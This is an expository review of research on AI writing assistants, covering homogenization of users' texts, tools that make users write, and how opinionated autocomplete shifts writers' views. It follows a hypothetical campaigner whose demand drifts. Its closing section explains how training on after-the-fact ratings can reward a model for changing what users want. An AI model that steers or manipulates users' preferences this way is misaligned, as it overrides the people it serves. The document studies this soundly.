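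Writing down a few ideas before using a model takes less work than writing a whole draft. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, for example that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own before they could open it. People who wrote their own ideas first had more ideas and less overlap with the model's, and they felt more autonomy and ownership. They took 711 seconds on average, compared with 575 for those who had GPT-4 from the start.

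The rule guaranteed part of this result, because three ideas were on the page before the model could influence anyone. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether thinking alone first changes how people use a model later. But the guarantee is itself useful to someone who wants control. Before opening the chat, Carol could have taken two minutes to write down when fares should end and who should pay. She would then have had a short plan to paste into her first request, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a plan survives the model's revisions better than a draft does.

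### Tools that leave the writing to the user

A tool can also be built so that the model asks questions instead of writing the text. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this with 486 people who thought of new uses for car sensors and then refined their ideas. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a model that rewrote their idea, asked questions about it, offered tips, or behaved like an ordinary chatbot. A fifth group had no model.

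When the model rewrote people's ideas, experts from the car industry judged them substantially better, but the ideas became less varied and people felt less ownership of them. When the model asked questions, the ideas also improved and became more varied, without the loss of ownership. A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on product ideas, supported these findings. This is good evidence that it matters what the model is asked to do. However, the evidence concerns short ideas, and an article requires someone to write far more text.

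*LLM Asks, You Write* (Chen, Rau and Ma, 2025) tested having the model ask questions for longer texts. Sixteen students at Tsinghua University in Beijing each wrote two short pieces about their own lives, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with a model that asked questions while they wrote. They spent 57% of their time writing when the model asked questions, compared with 39% with the ordinary chatbot. Their average ratings were also higher with the questions, at 5.79 compared with 5.24 for sense of agency and 4.19 compared with 3.47 for ownership. They did not find the work more demanding, and two days later they judged the text written with the questions to be more authentic.

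Chen and colleagues studied only sixteen students, all from one university, and do not report whether the texts were better. Their tool could also polish the finished draft on request. A student who accepted the polished version without further changes would have left the final edit to the model, much as Li and colleagues' drafters did.

Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose tools that produce nothing unless the user keeps making choices. They describe how much a tool does on its own with an amplification ratio,

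$$\text{amplification ratio} = \frac{\text{information in the tool's output}}{\text{information in the user's input}}.$$

Carol's first request was about 20 words long, and the model produced a 700-word article from it. If every word carried the same amount of information, the article would contain about 35 times as much information as her request. For a text she typed entirely herself, the ratio would be 1.

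In Arnold and Kim's first design, the user asks for a revision as usual but then has to type the model's answer herself. Buttons above the keyboard show the model's most likely next words, as on a phone. Arnold and Kim imagine an editor named Alex who wants to make a Wikipedia introduction to a book more engaging. The buttons show "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". Seeing these together, Alex realizes that the suggestions are only exaggerations, reads the rest of the article to find out what is interesting about the book, and types "a structured".

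Carol might similarly have seen buttons offering "launch", "consider" and "pilot" after "The council should". She would have had to pick one or type "abolish", whereas the chatbot made that choice for her.

The second design highlights places in the user's own text where a change might serve her goal. When she points at a highlighted word, a one-word hint appears, and she has to work out the edit herself. Chen and colleagues mention related earlier research in which deliberately imperfect suggestions led writers to rewrite more.

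Both of Arnold and Kim's tools are slower than a chatbot by design, and only the researchers and a few other people have tried them. A hurried user could still keep tapping the first button and end up with the model's text. The testers found the tools helpful for trimming and clarifying sentences, and the typing tool also helped with first drafts. Neither helped with large-scale revision, because both draw attention to one word or phrase at a time. If the pilot were already in the article, with the headline and half the argument built around it, Carol would have to notice that on her own.

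## Whether different users end up with similar texts

Suppose fifty people in fifty cities ask the same chatbot for an article in favour of free buses, and each sends the result to a local paper. If the model has strong defaults, many of the articles will open with a single mother at a bus stop and end with a call for a pilot scheme. Neither the writers nor the editors would notice the similarity, because each of them sees only one article.

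Homogenization means that different users' texts are more similar than they would have been without the model. To measure it, researchers need a set of texts written with the model and a set written without it for the same task. They usually compare the diversity of the two sets, which is one minus the average similarity between texts, as in Li and colleagues' study of stories. The unassisted set is essential because articles that argue for the same thing, such as free buses, have a lot in common even when no model is used.

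### Similar texts that still depend on their users

In this hypothetical example, proposals are rated by how cautious they are, from 0 (abolish all fares next year) to 10 (commission another study). Carol aims for 0, and two other writers aim for 4 and 8. The model's default is 6, and each article ends up halfway between the writer's aim and the default. The last column shows a different model, which picks a proposal at random regardless of the writer's aim.

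| | Aim | Halfway to the default | Random proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Second writer | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Third writer | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Average gap between two writers | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

The halfway model cuts the average gap in half, but each result still depends on its user. If Carol had aimed at 8, she would have got 7 instead of 3. The other two users can correct for the model's pull once they know about it. The second writer can ask for 2 to get 4, and the third can ask for 10 to get 8. Carol can't do this, because she would have to ask for −6. The lowest she can get by asking is 3, so she would have to write her demand in by hand.

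The random model preserves all the diversity and gives nobody any control. Most real cases probably combine the two. Write $a$ for a writer's aim and $\varepsilon$ for random variation that has nothing to do with the aim. The result is then $y = \tfrac{1}{2}a + 3 + \varepsilon$, and its variance, a measure of spread, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \tfrac{1}{4}\operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

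The three aims have a variance of 10.7 but contribute only 2.7 to the variance of the results. A designer could add enough randomness to bring the total back to 10.7. A researcher who measured diversity would then find no loss, even though three-quarters of the variance would come from chance.

Some proposed remedies for homogenization rely partly on chance. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a model wrote 300 story plots while playing ten different characters. Writers could request one or up to five plots, which the program picked at random. If two writers' stories differ because they received different plots, the difference doesn't come from anything the writers wanted. But the method doesn't take control away either, because a writer can ignore a plot she dislikes, and five plots give her some choice.

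Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, use a mathematical model to explain why texts might end up between the user's aim and the default. In the model, users know what they want, but explaining it to the AI takes effort, which they weigh against how badly the result would fit. People with common preferences accept the default because it is close enough. People with unusual preferences explain more, and those with the most unusual ones do the work themselves. People in between end up with the texts furthest from what they wanted, because their preferences are too unusual for the default but not unusual enough to make working alone worthwhile.

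Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the texts vary less than the users' preferences do, even though every user makes a sensible choice. If developers then train the next AI on those texts, the variety can shrink further. Making it easier for people to explain what they want counteracts this by making the texts depend more on their users, which random variation would not do.

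### The early experiments

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 experienced writers wrote 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to get five suggestions for continuing the text.

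The researchers reduced each essay to its main points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. Each model wrote about a third of the text, so the amount of help doesn't explain the difference. InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, which suggests that training on human feedback had made the model's suggestions less varied.

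The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as when they wrote alone. The texts became more similar mainly because people accepted similar suggestions. A writer could therefore avoid most of the effect by rejecting suggestions, which is fairly encouraging for user control. However, each writer used the system only briefly, and longer use might have different effects.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar pattern in fiction. As Li and colleagues summarize it, story ideas from an AI made different writers' stories more alike, but readers found the individual stories more creative. So each writer still had a reason to use the ideas.

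In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked whether AI suggestions change some users' writing more than others'. They had 60 people in India and 58 in the United States write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half of them saw short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

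When participants wrote with AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The Indian essays moved closer to unassisted American ones than the American essays did to unassisted Indian ones. Although Indian participants accepted only about a quarter of the suggestions they saw, the model wrote about half of their final text.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to tell from an essay whether its writer was Indian or American. This is closer to a test of control because it measures how much the text depends on who wrote it. The program was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so the program could detect almost no difference between the two groups' emails. The study was small,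 though, and its 2,784 comparisons between unassisted Indian and American essays came from only 53 people, so the exact figures are less certain than they look.

### How large the effect is

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect. The effect did not seem to come from journals favouring positive results. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the effect as $d = 0.334$, where $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random assisted text would have about a 59% chance of being more typical of its group than a random unassisted one, compared with 50% if the AI made no difference.

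The effect was stronger when the task limited what ideas could be about than when almost anything was allowed. Writing an article that has to support free buses is probably closer to the limited kind of task. According to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, de Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect in studies that compared real groups outside the laboratory. They liken the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different.

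An effect of this size may matter more as more people use the same models. Suppose a model makes two texts more alike only if both writers used it. It would then affect 25% of all pairs of texts when 50% of writers use it, and 81% when 90% do. The meta-analysis combines studies of fairly small groups, so it doesn't show how much more alike texts have become in practice.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) reports that AI rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. These percentages come from a test in which models rewrote 2,000 texts. The study covers more than 880,000 texts in total, but most of them belong to an observational part that tracked published writing over time.

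The observational part used about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts, all from 2018 or later. The researchers scored each text for complexity, using features such as how often it repeats words and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They calculated how much the scores varied within each month. The variance declined in all three sources after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but it fell nearly three times as fast after the release.

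Other things changed after 2022, so the timing alone can't show that ChatGPT was responsible. The researchers checked whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped predict the variance in later months. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles. The evidence from the stories is fairly weak, because the prediction used the previous 20 months of data and the series ended only two years after ChatGPT appeared.

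The rewriting test gives better evidence about cause. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In the main comparison, variance dropped significantly in ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and source. It rose in one, from 0.0090 to 0.0111, when Llama improved the grammar of abstracts.

The percentage drop in variance is larger than the percentage by which the texts moved closer together. In the example with Carol, the gaps halved but the variance fell by 75%. If every text moved the same share of the way toward a common level, a 21% to 50% drop in variance would mean that each moved about 11% to 29% of the way. The models are old, and nobody checked or rejected their changes, as a user might have.

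Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which analyzes 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. They found no evidence that the papers had become more alike, and vocabulary had become more varied. Papers did begin to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but the level was back to normal by 2026.

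The vocabulary result conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because fifty articles can each use a rich vocabulary and still tell the same story about the same single mother. In Sourati and colleagues' data, the average complexity of the texts rose while the differences between them shrank. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, suggestions gave Indian participants a more varied vocabulary, which made their essays more like the American ones.

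The result for shared phrases is stronger counter-evidence because it compares papers with one another. Kosch and colleagues also found that words typical of AI writing became much more common around 2024 and then faded. Authors may have learned to remove them, or newer models may use them less. Either way, widespread use of the same phrases might last only a few years. Phrase counts can't show whether the papers' ideas became more alike.

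### Style or meaning

Homogenization would matter less to Carol if it affected only style, because her article could sound like forty-nine others and still demand what she wanted. But if models also make people's ideas more alike, fifty campaigners with different demands could all end up asking for a pilot. A council that received their articles might think the campaigners had reached the same view independently.

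Sourati and colleagues argue that rewriting changes style but keeps the core content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs by hand and rated nearly all very similar. This is good evidence that the models did not replace the stories, but a rewrite with such a high similarity could still change a demand or reverse a reason.

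Style can also carry information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess facts about authors from their original texts, then tested the programs on AI-rewritten versions. For speeches from the US Congress, the score for guessing the speaker's party fell from 0.664 to 0.591 (random guessing would score 0.490). The programs also labelled Republicans as Democrats more often after the rewriting. The rewritten speeches sounded less like the people who gave them, though their positions hadn't necessarily changed.

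Moon, Kushlev and colleagues argue in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that ideas are becoming more alike too, and that more varied wording hides this. They compared personal statements from 372,793 university applicants, written before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used a wider range of words, but the ideas within each essay were less varied, and different applicants' essays were more alike in content. An earlier version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, found particularly large shifts among applicants from racial and linguistic minorities.

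The applicants or the essay questions may also have changed over that period. But three controlled experiments by Moon and colleagues supported the conclusion that AI use produces this pattern of more varied words and less varied ideas. Even when raters considered many essays together, they thought the later ones were more creative, apparently because of the words. Reading many AI-assisted texts may therefore not be enough to notice that their ideas are alike.

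It is difficult to measure how similar the ideas in different texts are. *Echoes in AI* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4 continuing a story by Kafka. Its endings share few words with existing texts, so a measure based on wording would class them as new, although readers would find them conventional and much alike. Measures based on embeddings can be misleading too. They showed the diversity of Li and colleagues' all-AI stories rising slightly over two rounds of revision, by 0.024, but the plots stayed the same. The researchers attribute most of the increase to paraphrasing.

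The two sides also studied different ways of using a model. Sourati and colleagues gave models finished texts to rewrite, so a person had already supplied the content. Moon and colleagues' applicants could have used ChatGPT for anything, including deciding what to write about. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), which used a model to sort people's stories by genre, fits this explanation. When people still helped come up with ideas and outline the stories, the genres were not significantly more alike than when people wrote without AI.

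Models therefore probably make texts more alike in both style and meaning, but people who bring their own content lose less of it. Agarwal and colleagues saw both kinds of change in the same essays. Without suggestions, Indian participants wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and cooking biryani in the Malabar style. With suggestions, they wrote more about family gatherings and rich flavours. Three chose sushi as their favourite food with suggestions and none did without them, but three people are too few to prove anything.

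Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports on an opinion paper that goes further, arguing that chatbots are standardizing how people think. The studies here measure what people wrote with AI or after it became available, and people who still think differently can write similar essays.

### Whether similar texts are a problem

Some uniformity is useful. Passengers want the notices at every bus stop to follow the same format, and doctors want clinical notes written in a consistent style. Correcting everyone's spelling makes their texts more alike without removing anything they wanted. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding personal traits could also protect writers from surveillance or discrimination. Writers could want the uniformity in all these cases. Less diversity means less control only if it affects something the writer wanted to be different.

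People may also get better texts in exchange. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment as more creative, and several other experiments have found that AI help improves ratings. This gives individuals a strong reason to use a model, and Castro and colleagues' users would accept the exchange. But the people who benefit can be different from those who lose out. Each campaigner gets a more polished article, while the council hears fewer different proposals.

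Human editing also reduces variety. Newspapers have house styles, and editors often cut whatever seems odd. In Li and colleagues' all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the draft and the second revision. But fifty editors at fifty papers have different habits. One might cut Carol's story about a quarrel over a fare, and another might move it to the top. If fifty writers use the same model, its habits affect every article. So it's fair to compare a model with human editors, but even if the model changes each text no more than an editor would, it could still make the texts more alike.

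### One assistant or two

If relying on a single source of suggestions is the problem, using several might help. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026). Each participant wrote a short opinion essay and a short creative one. Some wrote alone, some had one assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and others had both. When people had both, one assistant raised counterarguments to the opinion essay and the other dealt with its logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one helped with imagination and the other with structure. The assistants gave short comments, and people could ask them questions.

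The researchers recruited 419 people, but only 247 passed the checks and produced two usable essays. A model extracted the main ideas from each essay, and the researchers compared the ideas of people who had answered the same question:

| | Average similarity of ideas | Gain in quality over writing alone (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

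People's ideas were significantly more similar when they wrote with one assistant than when they wrote alone ($p = 0.033$), but almost exactly as varied with two assistants as with none. Essay quality improved with either one or two assistants and did not differ significantly between them.

The direct comparison between one assistant and two fell short of significance ($p = 0.065$), so the experiment doesn't show that a second assistant solves the problem. The whole effect was also small, at 0.013 on the similarity scale. People with two assistants had a second model, a second voice and specialized roles, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The models themselves may not have been the main reason for the difference, because the group with one assistant was already divided between Claude and ChatGPT and its ideas still became more alike. A useful next test would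 give people two copies of the same model with different roles.

The second assistant also had drawbacks. People with two assistants were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and they found the help less useful than people with one did. One participant said that comments popping up from both assistants made them less sure of their direction. Carol might have had a similar experience. An assistant that raised counterarguments could easily have suggested a pilot, while one that checked her evidence might have asked who would pay for free buses. She could have answered the funding question with her parking charges, but she would have had to decide for herself whether a pilot made sense.

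## Whether users come to want what the model offers

A few weeks after the article appears, a neighbour asks Carol what the city should do about fares. She says it should try free buses on three routes for a year. Before she opened the chat, she wanted to abolish fares everywhere. The article would be a success by her own standards if she had wanted a pilot all along, but nobody can tell from the conversation whether she did.

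### Five explanations for one transcript

Carol may have discovered what she wanted. Perhaps abolition was just a slogan to her, and when she read about a pilot she realized she mainly wanted the council to do something soon. Or she may have been set on abolition until the model's article persuaded her that the idea should be tested first. She may have settled for a pilot while still preferring abolition. Or she may have signed something she doesn't believe, because it read well and she was tired of revising.

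The fifth possibility is that her attitude changes and she still holds the new one months later. This can follow from any of the other four, since people sometimes come to believe what they have written.

Preference drift happens when the model's contributions change what the user wants or believes, during or after the loop. Persuasion is the clearest case. Settling and insincere writing are not drift, because Carol still wants what she wanted before. Discovery is a borderline case, because the model may have filled a gap in her views without replacing a view she already held.

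To tell these apart, a researcher needs a record of her aim from before the first draft. Carol could write down what she wants the council to do, how sure she is, and what she would refuse to sign. After the last version, the researcher would ask for her private view and offer her an equally polished article that demands abolition:

| | Before the first draft | After the last version | When offered the other article |
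|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unsure how fares should end | Wants a pilot | Keeps the pilot |
| Persuasion | Sure she wants abolition | Wants a pilot | Keeps the pilot |
| Settling | Wants abolition | Wants abolition, accepts a pilot | Swaps |
| Insincere writing | Wants abolition | Wants abolition, disagrees with her article | Swaps |

Asking her again months later would show whether a change had lasted.

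The first two rows differ only in how sure she was at the start, which people are bad at judging. Randomizing which way the model leans helps tell these cases apart, at least for groups. If people's views afterwards follow the lean, the models are shaping those views and not just uncovering them.

In simpler tasks, a person's first answer is easy to record. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. If only the final answers had been recorded, every change would have looked like independent agreement with the AI.

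### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on whether a writing assistant changes what its users think. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 when they paused. For one group of those who saw suggestions, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other group that it is bad.

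People who wrote with an assistant that took a side were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants caused these differences, since they were assigned at random.

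The assistant affected the writing more than it affected the survey answers ($d = 0.5$ compared with about 0.2). Some people may therefore have written things they did not come to believe, although a single survey question and a set of rated sentences are hard to compare. Haste explains part of the effect on the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds followed the assistant most, but it also influenced those who took four to six minutes.

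Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made them stick to it. Those answers also differed between the groups, by 14% of a standard deviation. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier views about equal, so some people seem to have misremembered their earlier views or adjusted their answers to fit what they now thought. The difference is small, but Carol would be making the same kind of error if she sincerely believed she had always wanted a pilot.

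Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Of those who probably agreed with that side, 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed.

### When researchers knew the earlier view

Later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues provided the missing record. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two of them, which had 2,582 participants in total.

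In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without it. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments don't fully explain the shift.

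About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their views shifted too. Rejecting the suggestions kept the model's sentences out of their essays but didn't stop its position from influencing their thinking, so someone checking the essays for the model's words would have missed that influence.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's views weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier position toward the one the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not move on average. Settling for the suggestions or writing insincerely can't fully explain the shift, because the survey asked people for their own views, not for a defence of their essays.

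The researchers also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have had some success against misinformation. She suggests that people may need to see the warnings alongside the biased suggestions.

These experiments measured views only in the short term, so they don't show a lasting change of attitude. They also don't establish why those views shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their stated view to match what they wrote, infer their view from what they wrote, or have the model's points fresh in mind. If the last explanation is right, the effect should fade as people forget those points. A follow-up survey some months later would help distinguish between these explanations.

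According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. Carol could do the same, but the second experiment suggests that stating a view once isn't enough. Those participants had all stated their views weeks earlier, and their views still moved. However, they did not have their earlier answers in front of them as they wrote, and nobody has tested whether seeing them would help.

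### How a suggestion becomes the writer's idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how such shifts happen. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similarly biased assistant, replaying each session on screen so they could explain what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, so the figures from those logs are not a second test of the effect.

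People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but they finished only about 7.5% sooner. Much of the time they saved on typing went into reading suggestions. Interviewees said that when they paused to think of their next point, a finished sentence appeared on the screen, and they then checked whether they agreed with it. One trained writer began typing fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

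The suggested topics also turned up in text that people typed themselves. With the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished texts, and people had typed about half of that 14.5% themselves. Across all topics, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97, and the odds that they did so in their own words by 1.65. If each share would otherwise be 20%, these increases would raise the first to about 50% and the second to about 29%.

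These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continued whatever a person had just typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

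Some interviewees' accounts resemble the cases in Carol's table. One would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the model's suggestions, which sounds like discovery. Another was "kinda convinced" that social media does more harm than good, and began thinking less about the benefits. A third had planned to write mostly about benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", which is close to settling. Two who disliked the suggestions argued against them, so the model still influenced what they wrote about.

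Nearly all of this happened while the writers felt in control, mainly because they could reject a suggestion or edit the text later. One person denied being influenced because they had rejected some suggestions. Another recognized that they had moved away from a neutral position but was comfortable with that because they could always take it back. But these writers could judge only the ideas the model showed them, and people can easily agree with a point they hadn't wanted to make.

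### How far this applies to an ordinary chatbot

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-3 a strong bias to find out what such an assistant could do, and Bhat and colleagues also used a biased assistant. An ordinary chatbot has no hidden instruction to argue for pilots. It may favor them by default, but probably less consistently, so these experiments don't show how much it would change Carol's mind.

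The experiment's set-up suggests that ordinary models have less influence on people who state their views. With only one hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the opposite side, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep it on its assigned side. If Carol had opened with her demand, an ordinary assistant would probably have helped her argue for it.

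People also resist some suggestions more than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people write short stories, some with next-word suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. In some stories, every suggestion went against a stereotype, for example by making a president a woman. These suggestions sometimes led to more stories that broke the stereotype, but people overrode them much more often than suggestions that fitted it. Stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario.

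Single words are easier to override than whole paragraphs, and gender stereotypes are more deeply rooted than most people's views on bus fares. Still, the result suggests that a model has more influence when its suggestion matches what people already expect. Many people expect a council to run a cautious pilot, so Carol might read past that suggestion but would have stopped at a call to double the fares.

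### More neutral essays from satisfied writers

Abdulhai and colleagues tested a chatbot without a planted opinion. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly, either for information or advice or for less than 40% of the text. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

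Another model then classified the essays. The share that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone, and they reported about as much difficulty writing.

Chance decided who could use the model, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more inclined to hand over the writing, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Suppose that 40% of people would write a neutral essay with or without a model, and that the undecided use it more:

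| | People | Neutral essays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote alone | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Light users | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Heavy users | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| Everyone with access | 55 | 22 | 40% |

The model changed nobody's position in this invented example, yet the share is 67% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone, almost exactly the increase in the study. Researchers should measure the effect of access by comparing everyone who had it with everyone who didn't, but to measure the effect of heavy use, they would have to assign people to use the model heavily.

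The model may well have caused some of the increase, since models also changed arguments when they revised students' finished essays. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey users' actual opinions, but this is only a plausible guess, because the questions before the task covered people's writing habits and attitudes to AI, not their views on money and happiness. Users' satisfaction with a text that wasn't in their own voice fits best with the idea that they settled for what the model wrote, though they may also not have cared much about an essay they were writing for eight dollars.

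### What readers take the writer to believe

Even if Carol's own views stay the same, the article may give readers the wrong idea of them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK rated their agreement with political proposals, and for each proposal they listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

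Writers edited only 23% of the AI-assisted paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know how the paragraphs were written rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme in their views and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the paragraphs were AI-assisted. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme.

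The neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' study seem to contradict this, but the tasks were different. The models in Röttger and colleagues' study were given the writer's position, while Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could ask for an essay without taking one. A model may state a position more forcefully when it is given one and hedge when it isn't. Carol's article shows some of both. The model chose a cautious demand, then made it more forceful when she asked for a stronger ending.

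In a follow-up, warnings again made little difference. Writers who had to acknowledge a notice that AI can make their opinions seem more extreme edited and preferred the model's text about as often as others did. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. The researchers then had the model write several versions and automatically picked the one that seemed closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the model's text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the chosen versions also sounded less clear and confident.

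Readers saw the two versions as more alike when the person supplied more of the text. Averaged over 20 ratings, the difference was 10.5 points when the model had only a number to work from and 4.8 points when it rewrote the person's own paragraph.

The exaggeration may affect how persuasive a text is, as well as the writer's reputation. Other readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive than human ones overall, but the AI-assisted paragraphs that had changed readers' impressions least were no more persuasive than human ones.

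About half of the writers who preferred the model's paragraph to their own said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better. The model may have put the same opinion into better words, or their opinion may have moved toward the paragraph as they read it. Asking writers to rate their agreement a second time, and comparing that rating with the first, would help separate the two explanations.

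### Which Carol should judge the article

Even a perfect record of Carol's views wouldn't settle whether the article succeeded. If she wanted abolition before the chat and sincerely wants a pilot after it, the article succeeds only by her later standard.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. A reward function $R_\theta$ gives the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would assign to what an AI system does. Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the system's action. The system can aim to please the person as they were at the start, $\theta_0$, or as they are at the end, $\theta_H$:

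$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the model can write one of two articles, and that reading the one for a pilot would change Carol's mind. These are invented scores out of ten:

| | Earlier Carol's score | Later Carol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Article for abolition | 8 | 5 |
| Article for a pilot | 4 | 9 |

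The user initially favors abolition and would rate an article for it 8 and an article for a pilot 4, so the model should write for abolition if her initial view is the standard. But she rates the article after reading it. An article for abolition would leave her view unchanged and get 8, while an article for a pilot would change her mind and get 9. A model that aims for her satisfaction at the end therefore does better by changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots to aiming for satisfaction at the end, because people rate responses after reading them. Such training can reward a model for persuading its raters.

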